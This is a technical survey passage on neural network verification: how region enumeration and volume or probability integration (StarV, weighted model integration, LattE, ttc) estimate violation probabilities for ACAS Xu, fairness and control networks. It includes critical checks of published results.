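The 2022 paper's introduction identifies volume computation as the bottleneck, while its limitations section says that the grid is currently the limiting factor. Both can be true, because the grid multiplies the number of volumes to compute. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives running times, so readers cannot tell how much of the time goes to computing star sets, vertices and volumes.

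With b bins per input and n continuous inputs, the grid has bⁿ cells. Ten bins give 100 cells for COMPAS and 1,000 for ADULTS. The paper gives 11 continuous inputs, which produce 10¹¹ cells, as an example of an infeasible case. HEALTH has 11 continuous inputs, which may explain why it has no results.

Categorical inputs cause similar growth. Networks usually receive a category in one-hot form, with one input per option, where the selected option's input is 1 and the rest are 0. The method analyses every combination of options separately, so 11 categories with ten options each would require 10¹¹ reachability analyses. This affects the VSD too, even though it needs no grid. For the WSD, one could skip combinations that have no weight in the input distribution. If only combinations present in the data had weight, HEALTH would need at most 124,086 of them, one per person.

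Other tools for the same kind of specification do less exact computation. Libra, the analyser presented in *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, first runs an approximate forward analysis, then uses an exact backward analysis with polyhedra to describe and quantify the biased regions. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) splits the input space into boxes instead of using polytopes, and reports a guaranteed minimum for the share of inputs on which the protected attribute makes no difference. It often finishes in seconds on networks trained on datasets such as COMPAS and ADULTS.

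### Would Lawrence's formula or Avis–Fukuda help?

Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues propose two replacements for Qhull, each of which they describe as linear in the number of vertices. The first is a volume formula from Lawrence (1989), in *Polytope Volume Computation*. It applies to simple polytopes, in which exactly n inequalities hold with equality at each vertex, where n is the dimension. Choose a linear function f(x) = c·x that isn't constant along any edge. Then

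vol P = sum over vertices v of f(v)ⁿ / (n! × δ × γ₁γ₂…γₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the coefficient vectors of the inequalities that meet at v, δ is the absolute value of their determinant, and the γ's are the numbers for which c = γ₁a₁ + … + γₙaₙ.

For group B's triangle with f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂, δ is 1 at every vertex:

| Vertex | f(v) | γ₁, γ₂ | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1, 2 | 2.25 |
| (1, 0.25) | 1.5 | −1, −2 | 0.5625 |
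| (0.25, 1) | 2.25 | 1, −1 | −2.53125 |

The terms sum to 0.28125, the correct area. Two of them are at least eight times as large as the result and nearly cancel, which makes the formula prone to rounding error.

The formula needs the vertices as input, and Lawrence notes that finding them is most of the work. The program would also have to remove duplicate inequalities first. When it joins the lists for Aᵢ and Bⱼ, each side of the input box appears twice, so a vertex on the box's boundary satisfies more than n inequalities with equality, which the formula does not allow.

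The second proposal is the Avis–Fukuda method for finding vertices, which lrs implements in a later form. Its running time is linear in the number of vertices only for simple polytopes. When more inequalities meet at a vertex than the polytope has dimensions, lrs generates that vertex several times in different forms, as *lrsarith* (2021) explains. *Convex Hull Calculations* (2016) quotes David Avis, one of the method's inventors, warning that it is "extremely sensitive to numerical error". The program lrs uses exact integers of arbitrary length, which are slower than floating-point numbers.

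Enge (2020), in *[Re] Volume computation for polytopes*, timed these steps on a laptop. For a nine-dimensional cube, lrs found the 512 vertices in 0.010 seconds and Lawrence's formula took another 0.0036 seconds. A method that divides the cube into simplices with Qhull took 3.3 seconds, although it used a different Qhull mode from the one that reports a hull's volume. On a random eight-dimensional polytope with 20 inequalities, finding the vertices took 0.26 seconds and the formula took 0.015 seconds, while the Qhull method returned a wrong volume. Enge still advises against the formula as implemented there because it is numerically unstable.

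The two replacements could therefore make the VSD practical for classifiers with more continuous inputs and few categorical ones. They would do little for the WSD, because they leave the number of grid cells unchanged. Even at a microsecond per cell, 10¹¹ cells would take 28 hours for a single polytope. The 2022 paper also suggests avoiding the grid when the density is a polynomial, since a program can then integrate it exactly over each polytope.

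## StarV and the probability of violating ACAS Xu properties

The grid in the fairness study approximated an uneven density with one value per cell, which becomes infeasible with many inputs. StarV, a tool for verifying neural networks and the systems they control, needs no grid because it integrates a Gaussian density over each polytope directly. Tran, Choi and colleagues used it in *StarV* to estimate the probability of violations in the ACAS Xu networks. The tool lists the violating regions exactly but can only estimate the probability of each, and one published total disagrees with random sampling by a factor of more than 20.

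### A star set with a distribution

A ProbStar is a star set with a probability distribution on its coefficients. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, gives the coefficients α a multivariate Gaussian distribution. The probability of the ProbStar is the chance that a random α satisfies the predicate:

Pr(Pα ≤ q), where α has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ

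The formula does not include the centre or basis matrix, and the distribution of α stays the same from input to output. StarV therefore only has to integrate the Gaussian density over a violating region's coefficients to get the region's probability.

*Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, by Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, gives the distribution for the ACAS Xu tests. The inputs are independent Gaussians, each with its mean at the middle of its allowed range and a standard deviation of one sixth of the range's width, so the sides of the input box lie three standard deviations from the mean. This distribution depends only on the box and does not describe how often aircraft meet in each position. For example, Property 2 allows the intruder to be at any angle, but the Gaussian makes straight ahead the most likely angle, with about 90 times the density of directly behind.

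A Gaussian input falls within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973, so the box that bounds five independent inputs this way has probability 0.9973⁵, or about 0.9866. StarV cuts the Gaussian off at the sides of the box but doesn't rescale what is left, so this "input probability" is the largest violation probability it can find inside the box.

In the two-unit example, we can write each input as 0.5 + α/6, where α is a standard Gaussian truncated to between −3 and 3. The violating trapezoid then has probability 0.0610 and each violating triangle has probability 0.00766, for a total of 0.0763. This is much lower than the violation fraction of 0.3125 because most of the probability is near the centre of the square, away from the violating regions.

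The square contains 0.9946 of the input probability, which leaves 0.0054 outside. If we don't know how the network behaves outside the square, the violation probability under the full Gaussian could be anything from 0.0763 to 0.0817. Applying the network's formulas to the whole plane gives 0.0793, which is within this range.

### Integrating a Gaussian over a polytope

No general formula gives the probability of a polytope under a Gaussian. Cao and Katzfuss (2023), in *Linear-Cost Vecchia Approximation of Multivariate Normal Probabilities*, note that such probabilities require Monte Carlo integration, which averages over random draws. A well-known method from the mathematician Alan Genz handles one variable at a time, after a linear change of variables that simplifies the inequalities:

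1. Find the interval that the inequalities allow for the first variable, and compute the probability of that interval.
2. Draw a value for the variable from the part of its Gaussian inside the interval.
3. Find the interval that this value leaves for the next variable, compute its probability, and continue in the same way.
4. Multiply the interval probabilities together. Repeat with new draws and average the products.

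For the trapezoid, α₁ must lie between 1.5 and 3, which has probability 0.0655. If we draw α₁ = 1.8, then α₂ must lie between −1.8 and 1.8, which has probability 0.928, and the product is 0.0608. A draw of 2.4 gives 0.0644. Every draw gives a value between 0.0567 and 0.0653, so averaging a small number of draws gets close to the true value of 0.0610. Counting random points that land in the trapezoid would take far more draws, because each point contributes either 0 or 1.

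The method works less well on the top triangle, where α₁ + α₂ ≥ 3 and α₁ ≤ α₂. If we draw α₂ first, only the sides of the box limit it. Any α₂ below 1.5 leaves no possible value for α₁, so about 93% of the draws contribute zero.

*The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (Botev, 2016) reduces this waste by shifting the distribution of the draws towards the polytope. To keep the average correct, the method weights each draw by the ratio of the original density to the shifted one. It chooses the shift that minimizes the largest contribution a single draw can make, hence the name "minimax tilting". Botev proves that the estimator has vanishing relative error, meaning that its error shrinks faster than the probability as the event becomes rarer. Cao and Katzfuss call the method state of the art. Tran writes the probability of a ProbStar in Botev's form, as a Gaussian under linear restrictions.

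With either method, a sum over exactly enumerated regions still has an integration error, so "exact" in the StarV results describes the list of regions, not the probability. Independent errors partly cancel in a sum. If 10,000 regions have equal probabilities and each estimate has an independent error of 10%, the total has an error of only about 0.1%. But an error shared by all the estimates does not cancel, and a few badly estimated regions can make the total inaccurate if they hold most of the probability. Botev's theorem concerns a limit and doesn't guarantee the accuracy of any particular estimate.

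### The first results, from 2023

Goubault and colleagues reproduce the results of the original 2023 ProbStar study alongside their own. Their method cuts each input's distribution into intervals, combines these into boxes of known probability (600,000 for property 2), and bounds the network's outputs on each box. Its probability ranges are sound, so they can be used to check the ProbStar estimates. The table shows the violation probabilities for property 2.

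| Network | Exact enumeration | Time (seconds) | Filtered enumeration | Time (seconds) | Sound range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1_6 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,424 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.053 | 207 | 0 to 0.020 |
| 2_2 | 0.035 | 2,103 | 0.020 to 0.094 | 299 | 0.004 to 0.081 |
| 2_9 | 0.0010 | 4,561 | 0.0003 to 0.107 | 505 | 0 to 0.077 |
| 3_1 | 0.045 | 1,086 | 0.031 to 0.073 | 203 | 0.017 to 0.088 |
| 3_6 | 0.034 | 5,224 | 0.021 to 0.107 | 452 | 0.017 to 0.111 |
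| 3_7 | 0.0040 | 2,598 | 0.002 to 0.075 | 331 | 0.0001 to 0.136 |
| 4_1 | 0.0023 | 1,871 | 0.001 to 0.072 | 305 | 0.00001 to 0.054 |
| 4_7 | 0.041 | 3,408 | 0.021 to 0.108 | 419 | 0.013 to 0.106 |
| 5_3 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 419 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.033 | 140 | 0 to 0.039 |

All nine networks violate property 2, but exact enumeration gives them clearly different estimated violation probabilities, such as 4.5% for network 3_1 and less than one in 500 million for network 5_3. The other two methods can't rank the networks, because the filtered ranges all overlap one another, as do the sound ranges.

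Each exact figure lies inside its sound range and inside a second guaranteed range, which Li and colleagues computed for the same nine networks. These two checks support the larger probabilities, such as 3.5% for network 2_2. They provide little support for the smallest ones, because the sound ranges for networks 1_6 and 5_3 start at zero and extend to at least 1.5%.

Li and colleagues also list filtered ProbStar results, one of which seems to contradict the exact figure. They give a safe probability of at most 0.997192 for network 1_6, so the violation probability would be at least 0.0028. The lower limit from 2023 was 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, a thousand times smaller. Their other eight lower limits match the 2023 ones, so the cause is probably a misplaced decimal point. Their upper limits for the violation probability are the 2023 ones plus 0.0134, the Gaussian's mass outside the box. Without this addition,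 the filtered ProbStar ranges for networks 3_1 and 3_7 would be narrower than those from Li and colleagues' own method.

The 2023 study also tested two networks that control a simulated rocket landing on a platform at sea. Each has nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 ReLU units. The inputs describe the rocket's position, velocity and tilt, and the previous control actions. Property 1 requires a negative engine angle or a negative side thrust when the rocket is tilting to the right, so the unsafe set is the single polytope where both outputs are at least zero. Property 2 is the mirror image, for a rocket tilting to the left.

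Filtering discards sets whose estimated probability is below a threshold. The table shows the 2023 results with a threshold of 10⁻⁵. It also shows the width of the bounds Li and colleagues got when they ran the tool with a threshold of 10⁻³.

| Network and property | Exact enumeration | Time (seconds) | Filtered at 10⁻⁵ | Time (seconds) | Width at 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 0, property 1 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5,904 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.067 | 1,159 | 0.715 |
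| Network 0, property 2 | 0 | 13,133 | 0 to 0.105 | 2,216 | 0.832 |
| Network 1, property 1 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5,164 | 0 to 0.054 | 1,230 | 0.554 |
| Network 1, property 2 | 0 | 1,496 | 0 to 0.016 | 449 | 0.357 |

These networks have a third as many units as an ACAS Xu network, but one of them took more than twice as long as any ACAS Xu network in the previous table. On network 1 with property 1, filtering removed every violation that the exact analysis found, which left a lower limit of zero. The published figures don't include the number of violating sets, so the two exact results of 0 could mean either that no set violates the property or that the estimator returned zero for the sets that do.

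### Filtering on networks 1_6 and 1_7

For the tool paper, Tran and colleagues ran 90 queries on unsafe ACAS Xu networks. Each query took between five seconds and two hours on 16 cores, and all 90 took about 24 hours. The earlier verification found 45 unsafe combinations of network and property (39 for property 2 and three each for properties 3 and 4), so the 90 queries may be one exact and one filtered run per combination. The table shows two of these combinations.

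| | 1_6, property 2, exact | 1_6, property 2, filtered | 1_7, property 3, exact | 1_7, property 3, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output sets | 376,352 | 4,874 | 500 | 190 |
| Violating sets | 80,621 | 2,662 | 500 | 190 |
| Violation probability inside the box | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0538 | 0.986574 | 0.984972 to 0.985307 |
| Input probability | 0.986574 | 0.986574 | 0.986574 | 0.986574 |
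| Violation probability under the full Gaussian | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0134 | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0673 | 0.986574 to 1 | 0.984972 to 0.998733 |
| Time (seconds) | 1,287 | 228 | 7.5 | 6.6 |

The filtered runs estimate the probability of each set as it passes through the layers and drop any set whose estimate is below 10⁻⁵. The limits are derived in the same way as SpaceScanner's, with the dropped sets in place of the unexplored ones.

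On network 1_6, the filtered run was more than five times faster than the exact run and kept 1.3% as many output sets, which held about 95% of the input probability. But the dropped sets had a combined probability of 0.054, nearly 6,000 times the violation probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ that the exact run found. The threshold was too high for this network because StarV drops any set with a probability below 10⁻⁵, and the entire violation probability is smaller than that.

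Filtering also takes time because it requires computing a probability for every intermediate set. On network 1_7, it removed more than half of the sets but saved less than a second. For this network, every output set violates the property, so the exact violation probability equals the input probability.

The full-Gaussian range accounts for inputs outside the box. Its lower end is the violation probability if none of those inputs produce unsafe outputs, and its upper end is the probability if all of them do. For network 1_6, the 0.0134 of probability outside the box is about 1,500 times the violation probability inside it, so more accurate integration over the polytopes would barely change the range. Narrowing it would require a larger input box, but the property does not restrict outputs for inputs outside the original one.

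### Cases with a known answer

Every input in the box violates property 3 on network 1_7, so we know without integrating over any polytope that the correct violation probability is the input probability, 0.986574. The filtered run gave an upper limit of 0.985307, about 0.0013 too low, so StarV's filtered limits are not sound bounds. The error must come from the estimated probabilities, because correct values for the kept and dropped sets would add up to the input probability.

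The 2023 results contain larger errors of the same kind. On network 1_7, the exact run gave 0.976871, about one percentage point too low, while the filtered run gave 0.9801 to 0.9804. Filtering can only reduce the lower limit, so the filtered lower limit cannot exceed the exact figure if both are accurate. Network 1_9 violates property 4 everywhere in the box, which has an input probability of 0.989244 because four inputs vary. The exact run returned this value, but the filtered range of 0.9796 to 0.98 was too low.

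Results for a car with adaptive cruise control are also inconsistent. Tran used ProbStars to estimate the chance that the car gets too close to the one in front within T time steps and stays too close for the next five. The estimate is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ for T = 10, 1.9% for T = 20 and 1.2% for T = 30. An event that happens within 20 steps also happens within 30, so if the starting conditions are the same, the probability should not fall as T increases. One trajectory can meet the condition at several times, so the violating sets can overlap here and the calculation also involves inclusion-exclusion. The figures don't show whether the integration or the handling of overlaps went wrong.

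A similar check is possible for any network, since the probabilities of all output sets should add up to the input probability. But it would not be sensitive enough for network 1_6, because the violating sets hold only about one part in 100,000 of the total probability. Their sum could be wrong by a factor of 20 without visibly changing the total.

### Four hits instead of 91

Tran and colleagues also ran ten million random inputs through each network in their table. For network 1_6, they found a violation probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to four violating inputs. Exact enumeration gave 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to about 91. With that expected number, the chance of getting four or fewer is less than one in 10³², so random variation can't explain the gap, which the paper doesn't discuss.

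The sampling and enumeration figures may be relative to slightly different totals. For networks 1_7 and 1_9, sampling gave a violation probability of exactly 1, while enumeration gave the input probability, which suggests that all the samples came from inside the box. If so, the enumeration figure for network 1_6, 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, should be divided by the input probability, 0.986574, before the two are compared. This raises it by only about 1%, and we would then expect 92 hits.

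The small size of the violating sets doesn't explain the missing hits. Their average probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so ten million samples would usually miss any particular set, but there are 80,621 sets and a hit in any of them counts. The disagreement also isn't limited to the sets that filtering removes. The violating sets in the filtered run have a combined probability of 3.88 × 10⁻⁶, so ten million samples should produce about 39 hits.

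Small sets could still matter if the estimator is inaccurate for them, and its results for this network do vary. The 2023 figure of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ is twice the tool paper's. Goubault and colleagues reran the exact ProbStar analysis of network 1_6 three times on their own computer and got 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ on eight cores, 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ on four and 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ on one. If all the violating sets had similar probabilities and independent errors, the typical error on each would have to be more than 100 times its probability to produce this much variation. It is more plausible that a few sets dominate the sum or that the errors aren't independent.

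This variation is too small to explain the disagreement with sampling, because even the lowest of the five exact figures implies 68 hits. All five could be too high for a common reason, but we can't tell from the sound ranges, which contain both 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 9.07 × 10⁻⁶.

The samples may instead have come from a different distribution. The tool paper gives neither the sampling distribution nor the tolerance of its probability estimates. Uniform samples, for example, would estimate the violation fraction, which can be higher or lower than the Gaussian violation probability. The results for networks 1_7 and 1_9 can't rule this out, because every input in the box violates the property for those networks, so any distribution would give 1. The cause of the disagreement is therefore unknown.

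Network 2_2 would be a better test of the sampling distribution. Its violation probability is about 3.5%, so ten million samples from the right Gaussian should give roughly 350,000 violations. A substantially different count would suggest that the samples came from a different distribution. For network 1_6, one could rank the violating sets by estimated probability and recompute the largest with a second method. If a few sets account for most of the 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, this would show whether the estimates for those sets are too high without repeating all 80,621 integrals.

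## Weighted model integration and volumes in exact arithmetic

StarV can only estimate the probability of each violating region because its input density is Gaussian. Polynomials are easier to integrate, so if the input density is polynomial or piecewise polynomial, a program can compute the violation probability as an exact fraction. Weighted model integration (WMI) sets up this calculation for any problem expressible as a logical formula with linear inequalities, including problems about ReLU networks.

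### The network as a formula

WMI relies on solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). Their formulas use "and", "or" and "not" to combine linear equations and inequalities, and sometimes true-or-false variables. Each equation, inequality or variable is called an atom. The solver searches for truth assignments, which are choices of true or false for the atoms such that the formula is true and the choices don't contradict one another.

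Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, write a ReLU unit with pre-activation z and output h as

z = a·x + b, and h = z if z > 0, otherwise h = 0

Joining these statements for all units describes the network. Further inequalities describe the input set and the unsafe outputs, and a weight function w describes the input density. The weighted model integral of a formula F is

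WMI(F, w) = sum over truth assignments of ∫ w(x) dx over the assignment's polytope

The violation probability is the integral for "allowed and unsafe" divided by the integral for "allowed". Because of the division, w doesn't have to integrate to 1.

In the two-input example, the relevant atoms are z₁ > 0, z₂ > 0 and y ≥ 0.5. The truth values of the first two determine the activation pattern. The solver discards the pattern with both units off because y is 0 there. The other three patterns give the two violating triangles and the violating trapezoid. Integrating w = 1 over these regions gives the violation fraction found earlier, 5/16, and integrating w = 2x₁ gives the violation probability, 25/48. WMI is therefore region summation in which an SMT solver enumerates the regions.

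### Densities and properties it can handle

The density can be learned from data. Morettin and colleagues mostly use density estimation trees, which split the input space with yes-or-no conditions and assign a constant density to each piece. These conditions become atoms, so they can cut a linear region into several polytopes. Random forests also translate into formulas, so one can compute how often a forest and a network disagree.

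WMI can also measure properties that involve two inputs, such as monotonicity. The formula then contains two copies of the network with separate variables, and each polytope is a set of input pairs. This takes a lot of computation, since a network with R regions has up to R² pairs of patterns, and the input pairs can have twice as many dimensions as a single input.

Morettin and colleagues tested this on a small income classifier that was about 90% accurate. It had three inputs (weekly hours, years of experience and hourly wage) and two hidden layers of eight units. For each input, they computed how often raising that input alone raises the network's output. In a network trained on unbiased data, raising one of the inputs failed to raise the output 20% of the time. That input is hourly wage according to the paper's text, but weekly hours according to a figure caption. The paper describes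 the result as 20% of the input volume, but it is a share of the pairs of points that differ only in that input.

Their formula also requires the output to rise strictly, so pairs with equal outputs count as failures. In the two-input example, raising x₁ never lowers the output, but the strict test fails for 1/12 of pairs because the output stays at 0 when both units are off. Some of the 20% could have the same cause.

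### Running times on a 96-unit network

Boetius and colleagues criticised an earlier version of the paper for providing neither code nor running times. The current version gives running times, and according to a footnote, the code will be released once the paper is accepted.

The largest network tested has three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. For each of 100 test points, the task was to determine whether an input within distance ε of the point has more than a 10% probability of being classified differently. The inputs have a standard deviation of 1, so even the largest neighborhood, with ε = 0.2, covers a small part of the input space.

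Before enumerating, the program computes a range for each unit and removes the condition for any unit whose range allows only one sign. At ε = 0.1, this cut the average time from 276 to 71 seconds. The program can also divide the problem into up to 16 parts and stop once the violating mass found so far exceeds the threshold. The table gives average times with and without this division.

| ε | Probability of a changed classification | Test points | Undivided (seconds) | Divided (seconds) |
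|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | zero | 87 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.1 | below 10% | 5 | 154 | 151 |
| 0.1 | above 10% | 8 | 624 | 469 |
| 0.2 | zero | 72 | 100 | 102 |
| 0.2 | below 10% | 16 | 1,618 | 1,392 |
| 0.2 | above 10% | 12 | 5,067 | 2,744 |

Points with no violations are the fastest, probably because the solver finds no violating polytopes to integrate over. Stopping early nearly halves the time for the slowest group. It can't help when the probability is below the threshold, because the program keeps only a lower bound. Adding up the safe mass as well, as SpaceScanner does, would give an upper bound and let the program stop early in those cases too.

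Even so, the slowest group averages 84 minutes per point without the division, on a network with a third as many units as an ACAS Xu network. The approach handles many kinds of models and properties, but these times suggest it is a slow way to list the regions of a ReLU network.

### Splitting only where the density requires it

Suppose the density in the two-input example is 1.5 where x₁ ≥ 0.5. Where x₁ < 0.5, it is 0.8 if x₂ ≥ 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise. All the violating regions lie where x₁ ≥ 0.5, so their density is 1.5 regardless of x₂, and three integrals are enough. Their sum is 1.5 × 5/16 = 15/32.

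An older algorithm, WMI-PA, assigns true or false to every condition in the density, including x₂ ≥ 0.5. This cuts the trapezoid in two for no reason and requires a fourth integral. Spallitta, Masina and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness*, avoid such cuts by adding a formula that they call a conditional skeleton. In the example, it would include the clause

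x₁ ≥ 0.5, or x₂ ≥ 0.5, or not (x₂ ≥ 0.5)

The clause is always true, so it doesn't change the problem, but the solver still has to satisfy it by assigning values to atoms. When x₁ ≥ 0.5 is true, the clause is satisfied and the solver can leave x₂ ≥ 0.5 unassigned. When x₁ ≥ 0.5 is false, the solver must assign a value to x₂ ≥ 0.5, and this is the only case in which the density depends on that atom. SMT solvers normally delete clauses that are always true, so Spallitta and colleagues had to add an option to their solver, MathSAT, to keep them.

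In one of their examples, with two true-or-false variables and three inequalities, the skeleton reduces the number of integrals from 24 to six. In another, with compound conditions, the number falls from 20 to eight, the fewest convex pieces possible. Morettin and colleagues used an earlier version of this algorithm. The savings come from conditions in the density, but a ReLU unit that can have either sign in the input set still needs a truth value, because the output formula depends on it.

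### Exact integrals with LattE

Spallitta and colleagues integrate over each polytope with LattE integrale, which De Loera, Dutra and colleagues (2011) present in *Software for Exact Integration of Polynomials over Polyhedra*. The software stores every number as a ratio of two integers of any length, so nothing is rounded. It first rewrites the polynomial as a sum of powers of linear functions, then either divides the polytope into simplices or adds up contributions from its corners, as Lawrence's volume formula does.

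For a simplex with corners s₀ to s_d and a linear function ℓ that takes a different value at each corner, the integral of ℓᴹ is

d! × volume × M!/(M + d)! × sum over i of ℓ(sᵢ)ᴹ⁺ᵈ / product over j ≠ i of (ℓ(sᵢ) − ℓ(sⱼ))

The top violating triangle has area 1/16 and corners where x₁ is 1/2, 1 and 3/4. For the integral of x₁ over it, d = 2 and M = 1. The three terms of the sum are 1, 8 and −27/4, which add up to 9/4. The factor in front is 2 × 1/16 × 1/6 = 1/48, so the integral is 3/64. Doubling it for the density 2x₁ gives 3/32, which matches the mass of 0.09375 found earlier. Large terms that nearly cancel make Lawrence's formula risky in floating point, but they cause no error here because every term is exact.

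Exact arithmetic can be much slower than floating-point arithmetic. For a random eight-dimensional polytope with 20 inequalities, LattE's corner method took about eight seconds, compared with one second for Vinci, a floating-point volume program, including the time to find vertices. For a ten-dimensional polytope with 25 inequalities, LattE took 67 minutes and Vinci took 18 seconds. But Vinci returned zero for one seven-dimensional polytope whose volume is 3,185,049,600.

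LattE guarantees its integrals only for polytopes with positive volume in the space that contains them. ACAS Xu property 4 fixes the intruder's heading, so one would have to remove that input before using LattE. LattE also can't integrate a Gaussian. For Gaussian densities, Spallitta and colleagues replace it with VolEsti, which uses random sampling and gives no direct guarantee on the relative error.

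### What the exact answer is exact about

Network weights are stored as floating-point numbers, and every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a program can convert the weights to fractions without changing their values. A volume computed from these fractions in exact arithmetic is exact for the network as a mathematical function, with the given input set and specification.

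The deployed network can behave slightly differently because it rounds after each operation. Take x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2⁻⁶⁰ in the two-input example. The pre-activation x₁ + x₂ − 1 is exactly 2⁻⁶⁰, so h₁ is on. In 64-bit floating point, 1 + 2⁻⁶⁰ rounds to 1, so the pre-activation becomes 0 and h₁ is off. Such differences usually affect only inputs very close to a boundary, but the exact volume doesn't bound them. An exact result of zero therefore doesn't rule out violations by the deployed network, even when it rules out any violating region of positive volume for the network in exact arithmetic.

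The answer is also exact only for the density supplied, even if a density estimation tree fits the real inputs poorly.

### How the fractions grow with depth

Each layer multiplies the previous layer's coefficients by new weights, so the length of the fractions grows roughly in proportion to depth. If every weight is a multiple of 2⁻³⁰, the first layer's coefficients are multiples of 2⁻³⁰, the second layer's are multiples of 2⁻⁶⁰, and layer k's are multiples of 2⁻³⁰ᵏ.

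An ACAS Xu network has seven weight matrices, including the output layer's, so its output coefficients are multiples of 2⁻²¹⁰. If the weights are smaller than 2, each coefficient can need about 250 bits, compared with the 53 bits of precision in a 64-bit floating-point number.

Finding vertices makes the numbers even longer. A vertex of a five-dimensional region solves five linear equations, and each coordinate is a ratio of two determinants. Each determinant is a sum of products of five coefficients, so it can need over 1,000 bits. A simplex has six vertices, whose denominators may have no common factors, so its volume can need several thousand bits. LattE also scales each polytope by a common multiple of all its vertices' denominators to give the vertices integer coordinates. De Loera and colleagues didn't test polytopes from neural networks, so their running times don't show how much these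 long fractions would slow LattE down.

Each exact volume added could make the total's denominator longer. To avoid this, a program could round each volume both down and up to 30 decimal places and keep separate sums of the lower and upper values. With 100,000 regions, the two sums would differ by at most 10⁻²⁵, and the exact total would lie between them.

### Estimating the volume of a formula

Shaw, Sarkar and Meel (2025), in *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas*, give up exactness to handle more dimensions and more polytopes. Their tool, ttc, estimates the volume of the region where a formula holds. The polytopes that make up this region may overlap, which can greatly reduce the number needed. In one case, seven overlapping polytopes replaced 20,595 disjoint ones.

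To avoid counting overlaps twice, ttc keeps a set of random points with a fixed average density. For each new polytope, it

1. estimates the polytope's volume,
2. deletes any stored points that lie inside the polytope, and
3. adds new random points throughout the polytope at the current density.

If the set gets too large, ttc deletes each point with probability one half and halves the density. At the end, the number of points divided by the density gives the total volume.

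Shaw and colleagues give the example of two squares, each of area 400, with an overlap of 100. At a density of 0.1, the first square gets about 40 points. Processing the second square removes the roughly ten points in the overlap and adds about 40 new ones, leaving about 70. Dividing 70 by 0.1 gives 700, the area of the union.

In theory, the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true volume with probability at least 1 − δ. The main tests used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so if the true violation fraction is 31%, the estimate should fall between 6% and 56% with probability at least 80%. In practice, ttc doesn't fully meet this guarantee. It takes n random steps per sample in n dimensions, while the known proofs require at least 10¹⁰n², and it uses a faster volume algorithm without proven error limits.

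The results were nevertheless fairly accurate, with a median error of 5.9% and a maximum of 39% on the 142 problems that Vinci could solve exactly. With a limit of one hour per problem, ttc solved 1,112 of 1,131 problems, while an older estimator, PolyVest, solved 145. The problems were synthetic unions of 6 to 42 polytopes in 6 to 34 dimensions. Shaw and colleagues left out a standard collection of SMT problems because it contains regions as thin as 10⁻⁷, which the older tools wrongly treat as having zero volume.

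Shaw and colleagues didn't test neural networks, and ttc can't use the ReLU encoding above directly. The equations for z and h confine the solutions to a lower-dimensional set, which has zero volume in the space of all variables. They suggest measuring lower-dimensional volume in such cases, but for a network this would measure the graph of the function instead of its inputs. For example, the graph of y = x for x between 0 and 1 has length √2, while the inputs have length 1.

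One would first have to eliminate the extra variables, which generally means fixing the units' signs and so listing the regions. Those regions don't overlap, so ttc's method for unions would help mainly when the unsafe set is itself a union. For example, in the earlier variant where an input is unsafe if h₁ or h₂ is at least 0.25, the violating inputs form two overlapping triangles, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.25 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.25. Their combined area is 0.5, which ttc could estimate from these two polytopes instead of the four disjoint pieces used before.

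## Time spent on enumeration and on volume

Adding up the volumes of violating regions requires listing the regions and measuring each one. Most of the systems described so far either only list the regions or report one time for both steps. The table gives their figures, with a dash where one is missing. If a system also measures the regions, its time covers both steps.

| System and network | Inputs | ReLU units | Regions | Volume method | Time |
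|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact preimages, car parking | 2 | 20 | 13 on average | random points | 3,175 s |
| SpaceScanner, ACAS Xu 1_1 | 2 varying | 300 | – | guaranteed intervals | 33 min |
| Fairness classifiers | 2 or 3 | 24 or 32 | – | Qhull | – |
| Weighted model integration | 3 | 96 | – | integral of the density | up to 84 min |
| nnenum, ACAS Xu 4_2 | 5 | 300 | 484,555 | none | 15 s on 48 cores |
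| Hyperlyve, ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | none | 8 s on 64 cores |
| StarV, ACAS Xu 1_6 | 5 | 300 | 376,352 | Gaussian estimates | 1,287 s on 16 cores |
| Hyperlyve, Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | none | 940 s on 64 cores |
| StarV, rocket landing | 9 | 100 | – | Gaussian estimates | 1,496 to 13,133 s |

We can't use these times to rank the systems, because the computers and input boxes differ. None of the times is for volume computation alone, either. To find out whether enumeration or volume computation limits a system, we can look at how the work in each step grows, then estimate the missing times from published timings of volume programs.

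### How the number of regions grows

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit contributes one hyperplane. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use the standard limit on how many regions N hyperplanes can create in n dimensions:

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. The 20-unit, two-input network of Xu and colleagues can therefore have at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions, and it has 91 in its input square. With 300 units and five inputs, the limit is about 20 billion. For a fixed number of inputs n, the limit grows roughly as Nⁿ/n!, so doubling the units of a five-input network multiplies the limit by about 32.

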